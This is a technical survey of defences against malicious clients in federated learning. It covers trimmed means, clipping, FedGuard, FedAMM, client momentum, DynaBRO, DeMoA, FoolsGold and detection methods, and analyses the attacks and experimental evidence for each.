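Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, keep one defence but change its sensitivity every round. They build on Scope, an earlier defence against backdoors that exaggerates the large coordinates of each update so that hidden differences stand out. Scope exaggerates by a fixed amount. FAROS sets the amount from the updates:

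1. The server normalises the updates and computes their average.
2. It measures how far each update's direction is from that average, using the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle. The variance of these distances is the spread, $D_t$.
3. It calculates an exponent $\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-cD_t}$, where the operator sets $\varphi_{\max}$ and $c$.
4. It raises the size of every coordinate to the power $\varphi_t$ and keeps the sign.
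5. It finds a core set of updates with the smallest total distance to all the others, averages the core, and keeps the updates closest to that average.
6. It averages the original versions of the updates it has kept.

With $\varphi_{\max} = 3$ and nearly identical updates, the exponent is close to 3, so a coordinate twice as large as another becomes eight times as large. When the updates are widely spread, the exponent falls towards 1 and the ratio stays near two. The varying exponent is meant to amplify differences when an attacker may be hiding and to avoid penalising honest clients when the data are heterogeneous.

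But the number of updates to keep doesn't adapt. If FAROS keeps 12 of 20 updates in a round with ten malicious ones, at least two of those it keeps are malicious. The method also assumes an honest majority in every sample, and even an honest majority may not protect the core set. Suppose 12 honest updates all point at right angles to one another and to eight identical malicious updates. Each malicious update then has a total distance of 12 from the others, and each honest one has 19, so the core set is malicious. Real honest updates are more alike than this, but heterogeneous data make them less alike.

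The evidence for the adaptive exponent is weak. Hu and colleagues drew 20 of 200 clients per round, so sampling could change the malicious count from round to round, but they describe no test that varied it deliberately. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose from 6.0% for Scope to 8.2% when only the adaptive exponent was added, and was 4.4% for all of FAROS. The paper also reports several results inconsistently. For one attack on handwritten digits, the table gives a fall from 16.1% to 3.8%, while the text gives 6.1% to 5.8%. An operator should rerun the comparison before replacing a fixed exponent with the adaptive one.

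### Clipping so that an exposed round does limited harm

Clipping limits the damage when the malicious count exceeds $f$. In the ten-client example, clipping every value to a size of at most 3 leaves the honest values unchanged and turns each −50 into −3. With the mistaken choice of $f = 2$, the aggregate is then −0.25 instead of −8.1. The direction is still wrong, but later rounds can easily correct a step of that size.

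The difficulty is choosing the limit. If the server takes it from the current updates, a malicious majority can raise it. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, avoid this by taking the limit from the model's own last step. Their method keeps a running estimate $g_t$ of the gradient:

1. The model moves to $w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma g_t$, where $\gamma$ is the step size.
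2. In most rounds, the server draws a small sample, and each client reports how much its gradient has changed between $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$.
3. The server clips every reported change to the length $\lambda_{t+1} = \alpha \lVert w_{t+1} - w_t \rVert$, combines the changes with a robust rule and adds the result to $g_t$.
4. With a small probability $p$, the server instead draws a larger sample, collects full gradients and combines them with the robust rule to replace $g_t$.

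Clipping *changes* in the gradient works because honest changes are small when the model moves only a little. The proof assumes that an honest gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the model moves. If $L = 5$ and the last step had length 0.02, no honest change exceeds 0.1. Setting $\alpha = 5$ puts the clipping threshold at 0.1, which leaves every honest report intact if clients don't compress their messages. Even if all the clients in the round are malicious, they can shift the estimate by at most 0.1, as long as the robust rule never returns a vector longer than its longest input.

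Malinovsky and colleagues prove that the method converges even when the ordinary sample is a single client, who may be malicious. The guarantee holds when sampling changes the number of malicious clients from round to round, even if they are the majority in some rounds. The operator still needs an upper bound, below one half, on the malicious share of all clients, and there must be a limit on how much the honest clients' data differ.

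The larger samples are the weak point, because the server doesn't clip the full gradients. In a federation with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, a sample of 61 can't have a malicious majority, but a sample of 20 can still have one. A harmful shift from an ordinary round also stays in $g_t$ until the next larger sample, which comes after 20 rounds on average if $p = 0.05$.

Malinovsky and colleagues also propose adding clipping to other robust methods when only some clients take part. This suits training runs where small client samples are unavoidable. It offers less protection against backdoors such as Anticipate, which got past ordinary clipping.

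### Claims of robustness to a malicious majority

The server can't tell from the updates alone whether the majority or the minority is honest, as the earlier example of five updates showed. To withstand a malicious majority, a method therefore needs outside information or an assumption about how attackers behave. FedGuard uses trusted data, and FedAMM assumes that malicious models resemble one another.

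#### FedGuard and its trusted examples

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FedGuard*, give every client a few clean examples and check whether the returned model has learned them. Before training begins, the server does the following:

1. It copies the clean examples many times to make a public data set.
2. It trains 100 models on the public set, some honestly and some with known attacks.
3. It picks one honest model as a reference and compares the others with it on the public set. It records the mean squared difference in their predicted probabilities and the average gap in the probability of the correct class.
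4. It trains a classifier to separate honest from malicious models by these two numbers.

During federated training, clients must add the public set to their own data. The server measures the same two numbers for every returned model and averages only the models that the classifier accepts. If the classifier rejects every model, the server keeps the one with the smallest squared difference.

The method needs clean data, honest clients that follow the extra training instruction, and attacks that the classifier can recognise from the simulated ones. It doesn't need a malicious count. Jiang and colleagues tested 30 clients, all taking part in each of 30 rounds, with seven kinds of attack at once. They set the malicious share between runs, from 10% to 90%. With 90% malicious and strongly heterogeneous data, accuracy was as follows:

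| Data set | FedGuard | Median | Plain averaging, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 92.9% | 64.0% | 97.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.3% | 56.1% | 85.9% |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 87.3% | 0.3% | 99.2% |

The clean examples make up 0.01% of each data set, about seven images for MNIST. FLTrust, an older defence that compares client updates with one trained on trusted data, did much worse with a set of the same size. Seven images may be too few for it, since Yue and colleagues cite evidence that such methods work with hundreds.

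In a smaller MNIST test, seven of eight clients were malicious, FedGuard accepted none of them in ten rounds, and accuracy reached 84.8%. That accuracy is surprising because, with the data split that Jiang and colleagues describe, one client usually gets nearly all the images of a digit, so the one honest client would typically hold only one or two of the ten digits. A lucky split could explain the result, but an operator should repeat the test with several splits.

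None of the seven attacks is designed to preserve the model's behaviour on the public set. Malicious clients also receive that set, so a malicious client could train on it properly while harming the model's behaviour on other data.

#### FedAMM and similar attackers

FedAMM needs no clean data. Its server groups similar models into several clusters and identifies the parameters that matter most and least to each model. It then scores how closely these parameters agree with those of other clients and of the global model. It treats high agreement as suspicious because Gai and colleagues observed that malicious models resemble one another more than honest ones do when attackers are in the majority. The server accepts the cluster with the lowest score, clips its updates, averages them and adds noise to the layers that have changed least.

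FedAMM treats agreement between clients as a sign of malice, whereas most rules treat it as a sign of honesty. Its assumption suits backdoor attacks, in which every malicious client teaches the model the same trigger, but suits random noise less well. When 20% of clients sent noisy updates on Fashion-MNIST, FedAMM reached 88.7% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for FEDCPA, a defence that expects honest models to be alike. When 80% of clients sent noisy updates, FedAMM reached 88.1% and FEDCPA 68.1%.

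Gai and colleagues tested FedAMM and other defences against a backdoor attack, varying the malicious share of clients between runs from 20% to 90%. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate against FedAMM stayed between 3.9% and 7.2% across that range, but exceeded 90% against most of the other defences once half the clients were malicious. FedAMM's accuracy on ordinary images was 71% to 74%, a few points below that of plain averaging.

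The runs with 50% malicious clients are the most relevant to a varying count. If the server draws 40 of 100 clients at random and half of the 100 are malicious, attackers form a majority in about 42% of rounds and a minority in another 42%. The attack's success rate against FedAMM in that setting was 7.2%, the highest on CIFAR-10 but still low. Gai and colleagues also changed the count within a run by delaying the attack until the model's accuracy passed 20%, 40% or 60%. The backdoor fluctuated at first and then faded. Neither test covers attackers who repeatedly stop and start together.

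FedAMM's printed scoring formula may be flawed because it adds up the scores in a cluster instead of averaging them. If eight malicious models score 0.5 each and 32 honest ones score 0.4 each, the totals are 4.0 and 12.8, and the server accepts the malicious cluster because its total is lower. FedAMM still did well with 20% malicious clients. The code may differ from the formula, the honest models may have split into smaller clusters, or clipping and noise may have provided much of the protection.

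### Choosing a rule and noticing when it fails

When the operator has a defensible upper limit on the malicious share, the simplest choice is a trimmed mean with $f$ set by the exact sampling formula, plus clipping in case the limit is wrong. If the sample has to be so small that some rounds will have a malicious majority, clipping matters more than the choice of robust rule. Trusted examples are worth collecting because they make Hybrid-R possible and let the server test the model directly. If a malicious majority among all clients is plausible, stricter control over who can register is safer than relying on FedGuard or FedAMM, whose results depend on attackers behaving as expected.

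Each method has warning signs that an operator can monitor during training:

| Method | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean or median | The result jumps when $f$ rises by one; accuracy stays low for rare classes or unusual clients |
| Hybrid-R | Loss falls on the reference examples but not on fresh ones; the winning rule keeps changing |
| Random choice of rule | Accuracy drops after rounds that used one particular rule |
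| FAROS | The core set changes completely between rounds; the server always excludes the same unusual clients |
| Clipped gradient changes | Most reports reach the limit; the gradient estimate jumps after a larger sample |
| FedGuard | The classifier rejects every client; accepted models do badly on trusted examples outside the public set |
| FedAMM | Two clusters have nearly equal scores; successive rounds accept very different clusters |

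These signs can have innocent causes, such as a new group of honest clients with unusual data, so they are a reason to investigate clients rather than exclude them automatically.

Checking $f$ takes little computation, because the server already has the updates it needs to calculate the trimmed mean for every possible $f$. In the ten-client example without an attack, the results for $f = 1$ to 4 are 0.86, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70. With three clients sending −50, they are −12.0, −8.1, 0.25 and 0.25, and the jump between $f = 2$ and $f = 3$ shows that there are three extreme values. If the malicious clients send values within the honest range, no such jump appears.

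## Deciding how much history the server should use

Malicious updates that stay within the range of honest ones do little damage in one round, but the damage can add up over many rounds because an attacker can push in the same direction every time. The noise in honest updates changes direction from round to round and mostly cancels out.

Suppose honest reports for one parameter vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, and a malicious client's reports are always 0.5 too low. A single malicious report looks ordinary, but after 100 rounds the shift adds up to 50, while an honest client's random errors typically add up to about 10 in one direction or the other. A server that keeps a running total for each client can detect this difference, but one that takes a fresh median every round can't, even if the number of malicious clients never exceeds the tolerated number.

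A long record of a client's behaviour is useful only if the client stays honest or stays malicious. The operator therefore has to keep enough history to average out noise, but not so much that the record still reflects a role the client no longer has.

### Why a rule without memory keeps an error

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that some errors never go away if the server ignores which client sent which update in earlier rounds. Their theorem covers every method whose result stays the same when the clients' updates are shuffled differently each round, including the median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan.

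A small example shows the problem. A server has 100 clients and receives a mixture of zeros and tens in every round. Two situations could produce it:

- All clients are honest but their updates are noisy. Each update is 10 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise, so the true average is 1.
- The attacker holds 20 clients. The 80 honest clients always send 0, which is the true value, and about ten malicious clients send 10. The attacker varies that number to imitate chance, and would need more than 20 clients in fewer than one round in 1,000.

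In both situations the median is 0 and the plain average is about 1, so the median is wrong when every client is honest and the average is wrong when there is an attack. More rounds don't help unless the server knows which client sent each value. If it does, it can easily tell the two situations apart, because honest noise makes every client send an occasional 10, while under attack 80 clients never do.

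The theorem concerns strongly convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature of at least $\mu$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of clients is malicious and the honest gradients have noise variance $\sigma^2$, there are problems on which the expected excess loss stays at least of the order of

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

however many rounds the server runs. The attacker needs enough clients to imitate chance, at least $4(1+\ln T)$ for $T$ rounds, or about 41 for 10,000 rounds. The formal result therefore doesn't apply to a federation of ten hospitals, although the same kind of attack can still work there.

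Noise alone can also make a median fail, even when every client is honest. In a 2020 test on handwritten digits, Karimireddy and colleagues made each digit half as common as the one before and had 16 honest clients each train on one image at a time. Median-based rules reached only 75% accuracy, which a model can get by learning only the two most common digits.

### Averaging over time with client momentum

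The remedy in the same paper is client momentum. Each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the new gradient and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the length of the memory. The average covers roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds, so 10 rounds for $\beta = 0.9$ and 100 for $\beta = 0.99$. The server then applies a robust rule to the running averages. Honest clients' averages lie closer together than their single gradients, which leaves an attacker less room to hide a shift.

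Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum combined with a suitable robust rule removes the lasting error. Leaving out constants, the average squared gradient over the run falls as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\varepsilon\right)}.$$

With 25 clients, five of them malicious, this is about 2.4 times the value without an attack, but it still shrinks towards zero as training continues. In the theory, $1-\beta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, so a run of 10,000 rounds needs a memory on the order of 100 rounds.

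The proof assumes that every client takes part in every round, that all honest clients draw from the same data distribution, and that the set of malicious clients is fixed. The last assumption still allows a malicious client to send honest updates at first and attack later, because malicious clients in the proof may send anything. If an attacker holds the same five of 25 clients throughout, the theorem applies to a constant attack, a burst or any pattern of pauses. To apply it, the operator must count every client that the attacker controls at any time, rather than the number attacking in an average round.

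The paper combines momentum with a rule called centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's result $v$, shortens any client's difference from $v$ that is longer than $r$ to length $r$, and adds the average of all the differences to $v$. Even if every client in a round is malicious, the result moves by at most $r$. The paper's stated guarantee covers only cases where at most 10% of clients are malicious.

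The 2020 experiments exceeded that limit. They used CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 5 or 11 of them malicious, depending on the attack. Without momentum, all the robust rules, including centred clipping, lost considerable accuracy under the A Little Is Enough attack. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

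### When the attacker moves to new clients

Momentum keeps a running average of a client's gradients, so if an attacker corrupts them for a while and then leaves, the average still contains the corrupted ones. The next table, calculated from the momentum formula, gives the standard deviation of the noise in honest gradients after averaging, as a percentage of its original value, and the share of the attack's effect that remains once the client is honest again.

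| $\beta$ | Honest noise remaining | Attack remaining after 20 honest rounds | After 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no memory) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 7% | 82% | 37% |

Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, turned this residue into an attack. It needs three clients, or three equal groups, and only one is malicious at a time:

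1. The attacker takes over the first client and makes one large change to its gradient, which moves the client's running average by a chosen vector $v$.
2. It adds $v$ to the client's gradient in each following round, which holds the average in place.
3. After a third of the memory length, it moves to the next client and does the same. The attacker later returns to each client before the old shift has faded.

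With $\beta = 0.99$, the attacker moves to a new client about every 33 rounds. A client's shift then decays for about 67 rounds before the attacker returns, and about half of it remains at that point. From the second cycle onwards, all three running averages are therefore shifted in the same direction. A robust rule can't correct this because most of the averages it receives are no longer uncorrupted, even though two of the three clients are honest in every round.

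Dorfman and colleagues tried this on a simple two-parameter problem for 3,000 rounds. The error settled at a level that rose with the strength of the attack, but they saw no such link when the same client was malicious throughout. With $\beta = 0.99$, the attack needed only 90 switches.

An operator who uses momentum should keep its memory clearly shorter than the time between the attacker's moves. If the operator can't estimate that time, $\beta = 0.9$ is safer than 0.99, although it leaves more noise in honest clients' updates, which makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from them.

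### How far back four methods look

*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) introduced ByzantineSGD, which keeps statistics on each client over the whole run. It tolerates any share of malicious clients below one half and uses data efficiently, but its theory covers only convex problems and so excludes neural networks.

Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the idea to non-convex problems with a method called SafeguardSGD. It uses limited windows:

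1. The server adds up each remaining client's gradients over a short window and a long one. Both sums restart at fixed intervals.
2. For each window, it picks as a reference a client whose sum lies close to those of more than half of all the original clients.
3. It removes any client whose sum is too far from the reference in either window.
4. It averages the current gradients of the clients that remain.

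The permitted distance grows with the square root of the window length, as honest noise does, while a constant malicious shift grows in proportion to the window length. The proof shows that, with high probability, the server never removes an honest client if honest gradients always lie within a fixed distance of the true gradient.

Restarting the sums erases the record of old behaviour, but in the published algorithm a removed client never returns. Suppose an attacker takes over 60 of 100 clients, ten at a time, and the server catches and removes each group. Once 50 clients are gone, no remaining client can be close to more than half of the original 100, so the server can't choose a reference. Karimireddy and colleagues call permanent removal a high-risk decision. They also warn that clearing the list of suspects at each restart makes the result sensitive to the window settings.

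Dorfman and colleagues compare these windows with that of their own method, DynaBRO. With $T = 10{,}000$, $\sqrt T$ is 100 and $\log_2 T$ is about 13. The formulas omit constants and, for momentum, logarithmic factors, so the last column gives only a sense of scale:

| Method | Length of memory | Scale for 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ByzantineSGD | $T$ | 10,000 rounds |
| SafeguardSGD | $T^{5/8}$ | 316 rounds |
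| Client momentum | $\sqrt T$ | 100 rounds |
| DynaBRO | $\log T$ on average | 13 gradients within one round |

DynaBRO's server keeps no information about individual clients between rounds, so its memory of 13 is not a record of 13 rounds. Instead, each client computes several gradients in the same round.

### How DynaBRO replaces memory with extra computation

Averaging many gradients within a round reduces honest noise just as averaging over rounds does. Doing this thoroughly in every round is too expensive. According to Dorfman and colleagues, it would take on the order of $T$ gradients per client per round, or 100 million per client over 10,000 rounds. DynaBRO obtains a similar reduction in systematic error for far less work through multi-level Monte Carlo, a technique that makes expensive calculations rarely and gives them extra weight. Each round has four steps:

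1. The server draws a level $J$, which is 1 with probability one half, 2 with probability one quarter, and so on.
2. Each client computes $2^J$ gradients of the current model on fresh data. This gives three averages per client: one based on a single gradient, one on half of the gradients and one on all of them.
3. The server applies a robust rule separately to the clients' single gradients, to their half-size averages and to their full averages. The results are $\hat g^0$, $\hat g^{J-1}$ and $\hat g^J$.
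4. It updates the model with

$$g = \hat g^0 + 2^J\left(\hat g^J - \hat g^{J-1}\right).$$

If $2^J$ would exceed $T$, the server uses only $\hat g^0$.

Level $j$ occurs with probability $2^{-j}$ and its correction has weight $2^j$, so the two cancel on average. Over all levels, the expected value is

$$\mathbb E[\hat g^0] + \sum_{j=1}^{j_{\max}} \left(\mathbb E[\hat g^j]-\mathbb E[\hat g^{j-1}]\right) = \mathbb E[\hat g^{j_{\max}}],$$

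because every term except the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For 10,000 rounds the highest level is 13. On average, then, the server's estimate has the same systematic error as one built from 8,192 gradients per client, although a typical client computes about 13 per round. The price is greater variation between rounds and uneven work. Half the rounds need only two gradients per client, but about ten rounds in 10,000 need 1,024.

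#### The filter for switching rounds

The large weights create a weakness when a client switches between honest and malicious behaviour halfway through its gradient computations, perhaps because only some of its training examples are poisoned. Its averages then mix honest and malicious gradients. At level 10, the server would multiply any resulting difference between the two aggregates by 1,024.

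DynaBRO therefore checks the size of the correction first. With honest noise alone, the difference between the aggregates shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{2^J}$. The server accepts the correction only if

$$\left\|\hat g^J-\hat g^{J-1}\right\| \le (1+\sqrt2)\,\sqrt\gamma\; C\,\frac{V}{\sqrt{2^J}},$$

and otherwise uses $\hat g^0$. Here $V$ is the largest possible distance between an honest gradient and the true one, $\gamma = 2\kappa + 1/n$ depends on the robust rule, and $C = \sqrt{8\ln(16n^2T)}$ allows for chance. At level 10, the accepted correction can then grow by a factor of 32 instead of 1,024, and that level occurs only once in 1,024 rounds.

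### What the guarantee covers

Let $S$ be the number of switching rounds, meaning rounds in which at least one client changes sides between two of its gradient computations. Without constants and logarithms, the guarantee for non-convex problems is that the average squared gradient is at most of the order of

$$V\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta\gamma}{T}} + V^2\gamma\,\frac{S}{T},$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes and $\Delta$ is the initial excess loss. If $S$ is of the order of $\sqrt T$, both terms shrink at the same rate, and switching doesn't slow convergence by more than a constant factor. With more switching rounds, the error grows in proportion to their number, but it still vanishes in a long run if $S$ grows more slowly than $T$.

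The theorem describes how error scales in very long runs, so an operator can't use it to set a limit on switches. For 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 100, but 100 switching rounds aren't necessarily safe. With 25 clients, the full theorem multiplies $V^2\gamma S/T$ by about 31,000, so one switching round adds about $3V^2\gamma$ to the bound, and 100 add over $300V^2\gamma$. The actual error may be much smaller.

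Changes between rounds don't count towards $S$, so if each client keeps one role within a round, the guarantee holds even when different clients are malicious in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that convergence is impossible when the malicious set keeps changing, but their result concerns a server that gets one noisy gradient per client per round. DynaBRO's clients compute many gradients while their roles stay the same, which gives the server the repeated evidence it would otherwise have to collect across rounds.

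The theory of Dorfman and colleagues assumes that the share of malicious clients is fixed below one half and that only their identities change between rounds. The guarantee still holds if the count sometimes falls below that share, since malicious clients may send honest updates, but it does not cover rounds where the count rises above it. The proof assumes that all honest clients draw from the same distribution and that no honest gradient is farther than $V$ from the true gradient. Dorfman and colleagues leave heterogeneous data to later work because extending their analysis directly gives weak bounds.

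They also offer a version that doesn't need to know the malicious share. It finds a vector that has a majority of the vectors nearby, averages those close to it, and adjusts the step size automatically. As a result, it tolerates less switching. With 100 clients, 5% of them malicious, and 10,000 rounds, it can handle on the order of 11 switching rounds without a worse convergence rate, compared with about 400 when the operator knows the share and uses a strong robust rule. Both figures again omit constants and logarithms.

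### Image tests with changing roles

Dorfman and colleagues tested two switching patterns in 2024. They left the filter out of all their experiments. Leaving it out suits these patterns because clients changed roles only between rounds. They limited $J$ to 7, gave each method the same total number of gradient computations and averaged the results over five runs.

In the periodic pattern, 8 of the 17 clients were malicious in every round, and the experimenters drew a new set of eight every $K$ rounds. The task was MNIST, the malicious clients reversed the sign of their gradients, and the server used a trimmed mean. DynaBRO's accuracy stayed stable for all values of $K$ from 5 upwards. Momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ did well at $K = 20$ and slightly outperformed DynaBRO at $K = 100$, but $\beta = 0.99$ failed even at $K = 100$. A long memory can leave most of the running averages contaminated,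 because after one redraw about 72% of clients have been malicious in the current period or the one before.

The second pattern changed the number of malicious clients as well as their identities. In each round on CIFAR-10, each of 25 clients had a small chance of becoming malicious for a fixed time, with a maximum of 18 malicious clients. The server used a median.

| Chance of turning malicious | Duration | Average malicious count (calculated) | Better method |
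|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per round | 10 rounds | about 2 | Momentum ($\beta = 0.9$), slightly |
| 1% per round | 50 rounds | 8 to 10 | DynaBRO, clearly |
| 5% per round | 10 rounds | 8 to 10 | DynaBRO, clearly |

In the two harsher settings, malicious clients should form a majority in roughly 4% to 15% of rounds. These calculated ranges depend on whether a client that is already malicious can have its malicious period extended. Repeating the experiment with at most 12 malicious clients gave similar results, so DynaBRO's advantage doesn't depend on those majorities.

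However, the attack was mild. Malicious clients sent the honest average reversed and shrunk to a tenth of its length, so a median they controlled would move the model only slightly backwards. An attacker who waits for a majority could send something far larger. The test is good evidence that a short memory helps when roles change often, but weak evidence that DynaBRO can survive exposed rounds.

### Clients that take part only once or twice

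Momentum needs repeated updates from the same client. If the server draws 1% of clients per round, a client needs about 1,000 rounds to contribute the ten updates that momentum averages at $\beta = 0.9$. A phone that takes part once has no earlier gradients, so its momentum is its first gradient multiplied by 0.1, which leaves the ratio of noise to signal unchanged.

Computing several gradients per visit still works for such a phone, but it reduces only the noise from choosing examples on that phone. Suppose this noise and the differences between phones' true gradients each have a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 100 gradients per phone then lowers the total standard deviation from 1.41 to about 1.00, and an attacker's gradient can still pass for an ordinary difference between phones.

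A server without memory also remains vulnerable when most of the clients in a small sample are malicious. Allouah and colleagues describe the extreme case, where a server that samples one client per round can converge only if it never samples a malicious one.

Otsuka and colleagues address this by storing momentum on the server. Their method, DeMoA, which they published in 2025 and presented at the ICML conference in 2026, applies the robust rule in every round to one vector from each registered client, fresh or stored. If 5 of 25 clients are malicious, the rule always receives five malicious vectors out of 25, even when most of the clients drawn in that round are malicious. For a server that draws each client with probability $p$, the stored vector changes as follows:

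$$m_t = \begin{cases}(1-\alpha p)\,m_{t-1} + \alpha\, g_t & \text{if the server draws the client,}\\ (1-\alpha p)\,m_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of a new gradient. Shrinking every vector at the same rate avoids the additional randomness that would arise if the amount of shrinking depended on who was drawn.

DeMoA had the best accuracy in most tests with 20% malicious clients and centred clipping, including CIFAR-10 runs in which each client took part in 10% of rounds. It did poorly with some other robust rules. The theoretical limit on the malicious share can be far below 20%. In an example from the paper, with nearly identical client data and $\alpha = 1$, the limit at 10% participation is about 0.19%. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.01 would raise the limit to 18.5% but make the memory much longer.

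That longer memory matters if clients switch between honest and malicious behaviour. With $\alpha = p = 0.1$, a malicious contribution takes about 69 rounds to shrink by half. The proof assumes a fixed malicious set, and an attacker who moves between clients could contaminate the stored vectors just as they could contaminate ordinary momentum. Otsuka and colleagues note that they haven't tested attacks designed for stored momentum.

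DeMoA also suits a small federation better than a large population of phones. For a model with 10 million parameters at four bytes each, storing one vector per client takes 1 GB for 25 clients and 40 TB for a million phones. The theorem also requires every client to take part in the first round. Without that round, most stored vectors would start at zero, and a median over all of them would stay at zero until at least half the phones had taken part.

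Maric and Abbas suggest a more general test for irregular participation, which is whether honest updates have more total influence than malicious ones over a chosen period. They describe this as a conceptual starting point, because a guarantee would still need a definition of influence and a rule for counting old updates and repeated participation. For clients seen once or twice, an operator can get more from larger samples and clipping than from any record of individual clients.

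## Detecting attackers from the history of their updates

Momentum uses a client's past updates to make its next contribution less noisy, but the server still accepts something from every client. A detector instead uses past updates to decide which clients to exclude. If it works, the server can average the remaining updates as usual, even in a round that would otherwise be vulnerable to attack.

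The three detectors below date from 2018, 2022 and 2023. They all require the server to see each client's own update, so they don't work with secure aggregation, a form of encryption that reveals only the sum of the updates. The server must also recognise returning clients to use their history.

### FoolsGold: clients that push in the same direction

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, designed FoolsGold against an attacker who registers many fake clients. Those clients share a goal, so their updates tend to point the same way, while honest clients with different data point in different directions. A single round is often too noisy to reveal this, so the server stores the sum $H_i$ of all the updates that client $i$ has sent. Each round then runs as follows:

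1. The server adds the new updates to the sums and computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ of every pair of sums, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. Parameters that matter more to the model's output get more weight.
2. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, $v_i$.
3. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. This step, called pardoning, protects an honest client that happens to resemble the fake ones, because the fake ones resemble each other even more.
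4. It sets $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$ and divides all these values by the largest of them.
5. It turns $\alpha_i$ into a weight, $\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5$, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1.
6. It multiplies each client's new update by its weight and adds the results to the model.

With these settings, a client keeps its full weight if $\alpha_i$ is at least 0.62 and gets zero weight if $\alpha_i$ is below 0.38. Suppose the sums of two malicious clients have a similarity of 0.98, and an honest client's sum has a similarity of 0.30 to each of them. Pardoning lowers the honest client's similarity to 0.09. After step 4, $\alpha$ is 1 for the honest client and 0.02 for the malicious ones, so the honest update gets full weight and the malicious updates get none.

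One of the 2018 experiments used handwritten digits from MNIST and ten honest clients, each holding all the images of one digit. Under plain averaging, two malicious clients that labelled every 1 as a 7 caused the final model to classify 96.2% of 1s as 7s. FoolsGold prevented this attack even with 990 malicious clients. In another test of FoolsGold, Fung and colleagues varied how much the clients' data overlapped, on digits and on faces, and the success rate of five malicious clients always stayed below 1%.

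However, most of these experiments compared only the updates of the current round, without the stored sums. The sums were tested separately, on an attack by five clients whose updates were unusually noisy. The attack succeeded without the sums and failed when they were used. The good results against large groups therefore mainly support comparing clients with each other, and there is much less evidence that a long history helps.

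FoolsGold does worst against a single malicious client, because no other attacker is sending similar updates. To address this, Fung and colleagues combined it with Multi-Krum, set to remove one update per round. In their test, the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five at the same time, which neither method did by itself.

### FLDetector: updates that don't follow from the client's past

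*FLDetector* (2022) introduced a detector that compares each client with its own past. An honest client computes its gradient from the same data every time, so the gradient should change only as the model changes. The server predicts client $i$'s next gradient as

$$\hat g_{i,t} = g_{i,t-1} + \hat H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $\hat H_t$ estimates how gradients change when the model moves. The server computes one such estimate for all clients from the recent history of global models and combined updates.

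For each client, the server measures the distance between the predicted and the actual gradient and divides it by the sum of all clients' distances in that round. The client's score is the average of these values over the last $N$ rounds. If the scores fall into more than one group, the server splits the clients into two groups, treats the group with the higher average score as malicious, removes those clients and restarts training.

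FLDetector's rule doesn't need the number of malicious clients, but it can't detect data poisoning, as Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. A client that follows the training procedure on relabelled images sends gradients that are just as consistent as an honest client's.

### A forecast-error score for three clients

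Detection depends heavily on what the server does with suspicious updates afterwards, as a one-parameter example shows. Suppose the server predicts that each client will repeat its last recorded value, and scores each client by the size of the error. An honest client alternates between 1.0 and 1.1, so its error is always 0.1. A second client attacks in every round by sending −1.0. A third behaves like the honest one but sends −1.0 in every fifth round.

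The server can record every value as received. Alternatively, it can replace a suspicious value with the client's last accepted one, or with 1.0 if the client has none. The scores over ten rounds of an ongoing run are:

| Client | Average error, values recorded as received | Average error, suspicious values replaced | Error in an attack round, suspicious values replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.10 | 0.10 | no attack |
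| Attacks every round | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Attacks every fifth round | 0.88 | 0.47 | 2.0 or 2.1 |

If the server records every value, the constant attacker gets the best score, because a repeated value is the easiest to forecast. FLDetector's correction for the model's movement reduces this problem, since an attacker that always sends the same vector doesn't follow the predicted change. Replacing suspicious values solves the problem in this example, but it nearly halves the average score of the client that attacks every fifth round. With a limit of 0.5, an average over ten rounds would miss that client, but the current round's error would reveal each of its attacks.

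### FLANDERS: forecasting all the clients together

*Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* takes the second course. Its detector, FLANDERS, scores only the current round and replaces suspicious values in the record:

1. The server arranges the models it receives as columns of a matrix $\Theta_t$, with one column per client and one row per parameter. To save computation, it samples 500 parameters.
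2. It forecasts the matrix from the previous one as $\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}B$. The matrix $A$ captures how parameters depend on each other and $B$ how clients do. The server fits both to the last few rounds.
3. A client's score is the squared distance between its column and the forecast. If the client has no column in the previous matrix, the score is its squared distance from the current global model.
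4. The server keeps the $k$ clients with the lowest scores and combines their models with any aggregation rule.
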